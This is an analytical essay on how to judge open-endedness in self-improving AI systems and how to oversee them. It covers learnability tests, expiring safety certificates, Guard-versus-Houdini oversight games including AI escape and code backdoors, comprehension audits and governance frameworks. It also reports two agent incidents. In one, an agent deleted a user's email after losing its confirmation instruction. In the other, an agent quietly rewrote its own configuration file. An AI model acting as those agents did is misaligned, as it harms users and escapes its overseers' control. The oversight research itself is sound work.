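It starts with one agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The program then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

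Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. On 50 tasks from a second test, Polyglot, it rose 24.0 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the whole of Polyglot it rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain was probably smaller on the full test because the program had picked its best agent using those 50 tasks.

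The improvements are real, since they still helped with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Progress also tapered off quickly when the agent making the changes stayed the same.

But the rising score doesn't show that an observer's prediction losses rose, because nobody froze an observer and measured its predictions. The language model and the rules for choosing parents never changed, and a percentage score can't rise forever. The paper leaves open whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run. The run also shows why a judge shouldn't declare a plateau too early. At iterations 4 and 56, a new agent scored lower than its parent, yet the same line of descent later produced an agent better than all its predecessors.

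Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made one of the fixed parts editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written procedure turns test results into instructions for the next change. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure too. The researchers ran each method five times. After 100 iterations, the hyperagents' median score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an existing agent designed by people. The starting score was 0 because the first agent didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

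The strongest result is on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Hyperagents that had evolved on other tasks reached a median score of 0.630 within 50 iterations, while the original agent stayed at 0. The gain was almost as large (0.620) when the researchers transferred only the part that makes modifications, so these agents had learned something general about how to improve an agent.

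The longer runs are less encouraging. Transferred hyperagents that could keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations reached 0.640, barely more than the 0.630 they reached in 50 iterations with the modifying part held fixed. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 in 200 iterations, which wasn't significantly lower. The uncertainties are too wide to prove a plateau, but the scores show no sign of acceleration. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The tasks, language models and evaluation stayed fixed, as did the selection of parents in the main experiments.

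Other successors change how the search works. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent learn from its attempts at several tasks, or from another lineage's attempt at the same task, whereas earlier systems typically used a single failure. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Such changes could raise the scores or delay a plateau, but only longer runs could show which.

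### AlphaEvolve and similar systems

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves programs that solve a given problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model makes altered copies of the better programs, and an evaluator scores them. The user typically supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that the user also writes the problem statement and a simple first program, and that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards guided AlphaEvolve well.

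AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical constructions, but each run works on a problem that someone chose. If the judge counts its discoveries across many problems as the artifacts, the system that produces them includes the people who choose the problems. If the judge counts the programs within one run, the judge has to ask how long that run keeps producing anything new. Comparisons of best scores don't measure this. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

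In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 whole runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, though not AlphaEvolve itself. The runs covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, and each had 100 iterations. In mathematics, the median run found its best program after about 75 iterations, and only about six successive changes separated that program from the first one. In programming, it took about 49 iterations and four changes. Most iterations therefore contributed nothing to the final result.

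The systems also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code they added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected because the stock of deleted lines gets larger as a run goes on, but with this much repetition, counting changes would greatly overstate novelty.

In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues took mathematics programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only each program's numerical settings, using an automatic search with 24 trials. In 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the result with the run's final best score, the tuned program matched or beat it. Ordinary tuning could therefore have achieved much of the later progress.

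These results show that a best score can keep rising after a system has mostly stopped finding new structures. They don't show that such systems must run out of ideas, because the runs were short and the models were weaker than today's best. The published figures for AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their successors show at most that some of these systems keep improving on set tasks for the length of the run, which is not enough to establish open-endedness by the 2024 definition.

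### When builders certify their own systems

Claims about these systems are often stronger than the evidence. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and a related system, Gödel Agent, as "fully open-ended systems", although the builders of Hyperagents list several limits on open-ended progress. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), which replaces Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models, calls creating credibly open-ended artificial systems an open problem.

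The people who build a system often judge for themselves whether it is open-ended. *TerraLingua* (2026) presents a simulated world in which language-model agents create and extend one another's texts. Its builders argue sensibly that novelty isn't enough and that texts must also persist, build on earlier ones and become more complex. In their experiments, two conditions with high novelty scored only 0.63 and 0.60 for complexity, against 0.73 for the best condition. They conclude that their world supports open-ended cultural evolution, but they also chose the measures and decided what counted as a pass.

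The ROTATE paper claims that its method, which trains an agent with newly generated teammates, meets the formal definition of open-endedness, with the agent's regret as the loss and novelty guaranteed by construction. But in the paper's own measurements, the highest regret the method could produce fell from one iteration to the next in most tasks. In one task it stayed below zero after the eighth iteration.

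This decline doesn't refute novelty, because these measurements supply only the first entry in each row of the table. But it suggests that it was getting harder for the method to challenge its agent, which a claim of novelty "by construction" obscures.

An outsider could fill in the other entries if the builders had saved copies of the agent. In one task ROTATE generated 30 teammates, so pairing each copy with every later teammate would mean testing 29 + 28 + … + 1 = 435 combinations per run, with no further training. The outsider would also need several complete runs, including those that failed.

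For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the main difficulty would be repeating the run. At two weeks each, 63 runs would take more than two years one after another. The builders have released their code and promised full logs, so an outsider could start with a single run, showing an AI model the first 20 or 40 agents and testing how well the model predicts what later agents do. One run wouldn't show how much of the result was luck, but it would show whether the test is practical.

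The outsider should also decide when the run stops. Builders who stop while the curve is still rising, even if only because they have run out of money, may never see the plateau. A contract for an outside check could therefore set aside enough computing to continue the run to at least twice its original length, with the same observer and loss.

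## Deciding about safety when the judge may be outmatched

An outside check on the laboratory's system might find that reading more of its results no longer helps people predict later ones. The system would then no longer be open-ended for people under Hughes and colleagues' definition. If the laboratory took this to mean that the system had stopped producing new ideas, it might relax its supervision just when its staff could no longer follow what the system was doing.

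Hughes and colleagues argue that people can't guide a system unless they at least partly understand why its new artifacts matter, so growing complexity can make the artifacts unlearnable and informed oversight impossible at the same time. They conclude that any open-ended system worth building must, at a minimum, be able to help human observers keep understanding what it produces, because a system nobody understands is hard to use as well as control.

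They suggest two ways to meet it. Researchers could automate the tools that explain a system's inner workings, so that the explanations keep up with the system. But such a tool would have to explain anything the system might invent. Researchers could instead design the system to teach its observers. Grandmasters have learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, which shows that people can learn from a stronger system, though researchers prepared those lessons.

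### Novelty without learnability

A specification helps designers, but a judge also has to interpret a system that doesn't meet it. To do this, the judge can give the same prediction test to people and to a stronger observer, such as an AI model or a larger team of specialists with more time.

| Novel for people | Learnable for people | Novel for stronger observer | Learnable for stronger observer | Likely explanation |
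|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The system is producing new things and people can follow it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The system has outgrown people |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The results are too hard for people, but the stronger observer has worked the system out |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The results are arbitrary, or too hard for both observers |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | The system has run out of new things |

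Only the first of these systems is open-ended for people, but the other four shouldn't all be treated the same way. If a system has stopped producing new things, its future results will resemble its past ones, and supervision that has worked so far will probably keep working. If it still produces new things but people can no longer learn from them, its future results will differ from its past ones, and watching it for longer won't prepare anyone for them. The judge should therefore report novelty and learnability separately, and treat novelty without learnability as a warning.

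A test with a maximum loss can hide this warning. Suppose readers choose the true finding from four options, as in the test described earlier. Readers who understand nothing will guess and get 75% wrong, however much they have read and whichever results the questions cover. Their losses stay flat, so the system appears neither novel nor learnable. A system whose results everyone can foresee would also produce flat losses, but with an error rate near zero, so the judge should check the level of the losses as well as their trend. Pure noise would also produce 75% errors, but if a stronger observer got only 30% wrong on the same questions, there was something to learn that people missed.

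Lost learnability doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. The formal condition is so strict that a forgetful reader can violate it. People can also sometimes check a result they couldn't have predicted, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

A more useful alarm would measure how much recent reading helps. The laboratory could compare people who have read everything up to the test with people who stopped reading 150 results earlier. If the up-to-date readers made 20 fewer errors per 100 questions at result 200 but only 5 fewer at result 500, people would be losing their ability to learn from the system's results, even though it still counted as learnable. The laboratory could then slow the system down or pay for better explanations before the benefit disappeared.

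The stronger observer can't simply replace humans as the reference, because an AI model may share the system's blind spots, and its ability to predict the system doesn't give people control over it. Hughes and colleagues also say that human observers must take priority for safety.

### What a formal criterion would report

Formal criteria don't depend on whether people can follow the system. If the laboratory counted methods that last longer than chance would explain, the count could keep rising long after its staff stopped understanding them, as happened with Geb. The bit-equivalent would also keep rising if the system used more and more information to earn a higher reward. The ideal observer based on Solomonoff induction could judge the system not to be open-ended, because it eventually finds almost nothing new in a closed deterministic program, even one that people can't follow.

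None of these criteria shows whether anyone understands the system or whether its results are harmful. A lasting new method for faking results would raise an activity count as much as a lasting new method for curing a disease. But a formal criterion is useful alongside a human test. If activity keeps rising while people's predictions stop improving, the laboratory has evidence that the system has exceeded their understanding, even without a stronger observer to consult.

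### When a safety certificate runs out

Sheth and colleagues argue that nobody can certify an open-ended system as safe once and for all. They write h(A) for the harm an artifact A would do, and M_t for what the observer knows after t artifacts. The estimated risk of a later artifact is its expected harm, given that knowledge:

R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t]

An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if one artifact meets the threshold and a later one doesn't:

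∃ t < t′ < t*: R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Suppose the laboratory counts a serious accident as 50 units of harm and anything else as zero. It sets ε at 1, so it accepts a 2% chance of an accident from any one result. After 100 results, its safety team estimates a 1% chance for result 110 and a 4% chance for result 200. Those chances give risks of 0.5 and 2 units, below and above the limit of 1, so a certificate based on result 110 would no longer hold by result 200. If the estimated chance rises steadily between the two, it reaches 2% at result 140. The team could approve the system up to that point and then evaluate it again.

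In this formula, both risks depend on what the observer knows at time t. The team already expects result 200 to be too risky, so the formula describes a failure that careful staff could have foreseen. It leaves out the more worrying case, in which the team learns something new.

Suppose instead that after 100 results the team estimates a 1.6% chance of an accident from result 200, which gives an acceptable risk of 0.8. It also thinks there is a one in five chance that by result 150 the system will discover something that makes accidents more likely, such as an easier way to make a toxic chemical. The risk of result 200 would then be 2.4. Without that discovery, it would fall to 0.4. The average is 0.2 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the team's estimates are consistent. The certificate is justified today, but it has a 20% chance of lapsing within 50 results. To cover this case, the definition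 would need to compare the observer's estimate of the same artifact at two times:

R_t(A_t*) ≤ ε and R_s(A_t*) > ε, for some time s between t and t*

If a system keeps running, the laboratory needs to limit the risk of the whole run as well as the risk of each artifact. If every artifact has an independent 1% chance of causing an accident, each one passes the laboratory's test, but the chance of at least one accident in 100 artifacts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

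### Unpredictable results and predictable harm

Sheth and colleagues conclude that the unpredictability of open-ended systems limits people's ability to anticipate harm. But harm is different from prediction error, and a system's outputs can be unpredictable even when the limit on the harm they can do is known. AlphaGo's moves surprised experts, but they could only affect the outcome of a Go game. If no possible artifact can do more harm than an acceptable level ε, the risk stays acceptable however surprising the artifacts are.

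One incident that Sheth and colleagues cite supports the objection better than it supports their argument. An OpenClaw agent with access to a user's email was supposed to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, it lost that instruction and began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Deleting email isn't a novel artifact, and it's obvious that an agent with permission to delete messages might delete the wrong ones, even if nobody foresaw when it would happen. The user could have limited the harm by withholding that permission.

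The objection works well for systems confined to a game or a sealed simulation. It is weaker for a general-purpose research system, because the harm its results can do depends on how people use them. An algorithm that breaks a widely used form of encryption is harmless on an isolated computer but could do enormous damage once published. The laboratory can hold results back, but then someone has to decide which ones are safe to release, which usually requires understanding them.

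### Control against creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that an open-ended system may also be hard to control because its designer influences the results only indirectly. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents come to pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of the designer's goal. In open-ended search, it is closer to a guess about which pressures will produce good results, so the designer is much like someone regulating an economy.

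Biological evolution shows how far a process's results can depart from what it rewards. It favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues see this as partly a benefit, arguing that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because people don't devote themselves entirely to reproducing. Strict control over what a system pursues might therefore prevent some of the results that would make it worth building.

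Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make weapons easier to build. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists study and share, which probably slows progress. They don't know how to get the benefits of the first society without its risks.

The biological evidence is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and devastated wildlife. The breeders could choose which of their captive animals reproduced, while nobody could recall the toads. This difference is an argument for shaping a system before its products leave a controlled setting, although two examples can't establish a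 general rule.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, but they propose experiments. In one, researchers run a system for a fixed time, copy it and let the copies continue with different random numbers. The laboratory could do this at result 300 and see whether the harmfulness of the results varied as much as their subjects did. If the copies explored very different subjects but none did anything dangerous, that would support the objection that harm can be predictable when content isn't. Showing this convincingly would take many copies. If ten copies were all harmless, the chance of harm per copy could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 2% would take about 150 harmless copies.

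### Safety measures that keep changing

Hughes and colleagues reply that if an open-ended system creates unforeseen problems, safety measures must also keep finding new solutions. They want safety to improve with each failure instead of depending on a fixed list of dangers. Sheth and colleagues suggest oversight systems that develop alongside the system they supervise and might be open-ended themselves. Monitors that need few resources could screen every artifact and pass suspicious ones to reviewers that are more capable or need more resources.

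Adaptive oversight is probably necessary, because a filter built for known dangers will miss some new ones. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that one OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to the agent's configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only after two weeks. A safety test run before the change would have measured only the agent's earlier behaviour.

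But if the overseer is also open-ended, people have to be able to follow it too, or the laboratory has two systems it doesn't understand. Hughes and colleagues also warn that two systems that are each open-ended on their own could interact in a way that stops both from being open-ended, leaving people unable to respond to new problems.

A simpler proposal from Sheth and colleagues is to limit how much artifacts may change from one to the next, or how complex they may become. This directly addresses lost learnability by giving people time to catch up, but it slows discovery. Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. They don't prove this, and better explanations could make a system safer without slowing it down. The claim is more plausible when the number of qualified reviewers and the quality of their tools are fixed.

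### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between overseer and system. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to supervise a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

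Here E_G and E_H are the players' ratings in that game. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then examined how a model's rating in each game depended on its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They used these relationships to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model were 400 points stronger in general ability.

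| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden faults in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger supervised systems, but they also differ between games, so the task matters as well as the gap in ability. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful against them. A laboratory might therefore get more from having two systems debate a result in front of a judge than from asking the judge to inspect it alone. But debate didn't help in every version of the test, and on one set of questions more capable judges were hardly any better.

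The estimates allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general ability, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. Direct supervision across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. Adding one intermediate model creates two easier contests, each with a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, each contest has an 82% chance of success, but all three succeed only 56% of the time, so adding stages helps only up to a point.

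These figures don't transfer directly to the laboratory. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the Houdinis were trying to win, whereas a research system might be hard to judge without opposing its judges. That makes the figures look too pessimistic. But the Guards knew the rules of each game in advance, while the judge of an open-ended system has to deal with kinds of results nobody has seen before.

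*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) looks for formal guarantees that would let a weaker evaluator supervise a stronger agent while it is in use. Its method combines two kinds of technique. One makes the agent cautious about its effects on the world, and the other, called conformal methods, uses past cases to set thresholds with a known error rate. Conformal guarantees usually assume that new cases resemble past ones. That assumption is less likely to hold for an open-ended system, so a laboratory using such a method would have to keep checking whether its past cases were still representative.

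People can also fall behind on work they could understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, where "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it.

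### Checking whether people still understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the staff responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Staff would explain, without AI help, how the work was designed, how it behaves and what it found. Different people could answer different questions, but for every important aspect at least one person would have to know the answer. The auditors would check whether the staff already understood the work when they approved it, rather than cramming for the meeting. If the staff failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

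Auditors could examine a random sample of projects instead of all of them. If a fraction f of projects would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen projects is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching one. At up to 90 minutes per meeting, those audits would take up to about 26 hours, plus preparation. When only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so the method is much better at finding a general loss of understanding than an occasional gap.

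These proposed audits test something different from learnability. A team might be able to explain every result it has approved but predict nothing about the next ones, or predict the general direction of the research while understanding few of the details. The laboratory would need audits to find out whether its approvals are based on understanding, and prediction tests to find out whether its experience will help with future results.

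### Who has the authority to decide

In practice, much of the decision about a powerful AI system rests with its developer. OpenAI divides the process into research, use by its own staff, and public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

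Staged reviews suit a product that changes little between stages, but a research system that keeps learning can change a great deal without leaving the research stage, as the laboratory's system may have done during its first year. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, comes closer to what such a system needs. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier model training run that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards).

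Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. It says that each level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Sheth and colleagues similarly warn that evidence from earlier artifacts may not cover later ones.

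Developers have an interest in finding their own systems safe. OpenAI has begun to bring in outside assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first. They evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This adds independent judgement, but an assessor's warning protects people only if someone who can stop the work acts on it.

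Governments differ in how much of that power they have taken. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), writes that AI progress has outpaced several oversight practices and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It offers technical advice and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. The EU's AI Act goes further and, since August 2026, has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the market.

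Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended AI. Such a law would need a test for which systems are open-ended. Using the term as broadly as Sheth and colleagues do would do little to narrow down which systems need an audit. If the law instead required proof that a system meets the formal definition, a regulator could never finish the test, because no finite run can establish novelty.

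### What triggers a new decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, doesn't use open-endedness as a criterion. Its highest tier for loss of control includes the example of a model that outperforms leading experts on varied, open-ended projects, but "open-ended" there describes the projects, not whether the model keeps producing new things. The tiers depend on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and the risk that it takes unauthorised action. The framework also considers self-improvement as a risk.

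Other safety policies and proposals use similar stand-ins. According to Bodkin and colleagues, existing approaches pause or restrict development because of dangerous capabilities or evidence of misalignment. Recent proposals add checkpoints for capability, limits on computing for research and a waiting period before developers may use a new model for AI research. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes continued development depend on proof that the responsible people understand what they are building. The closest legal requirement they mention is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limits, but doesn't specify how much the overseers must understand.

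Measures of capability and automated research are sensible triggers for a special safety regime, because they are more directly related to harm than open-endedness is. AlphaGo was open-ended for human observers over its training but needed no such regime. A system that could carry out a known kind of cyberattack would need one even if it never produced anything new. Still, any precise trigger can fail to track the risk it is meant to detect. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one said of automated research that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk.

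Capability triggers also don't show when an earlier safety judgement has gone out of date. The components of open-endedness could help with this. OpenAI's framework requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Falling learnability could be one of those conditions. The laboratory could state in advance that its approval lapses if up-to-date readers no longer predict new results at least 10 percentage points better than readers who stopped reading 150 results earlier. The approval should also expire after a set number of results or amount of computing time, in case nobody runs the test.

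The laboratory would also have to decide what to do when the test is inconclusive. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The same rule would suit the reading test. If too few people took part to show whether they could still follow the system, the laboratory would assume they couldn't and hold back new results until it found out.
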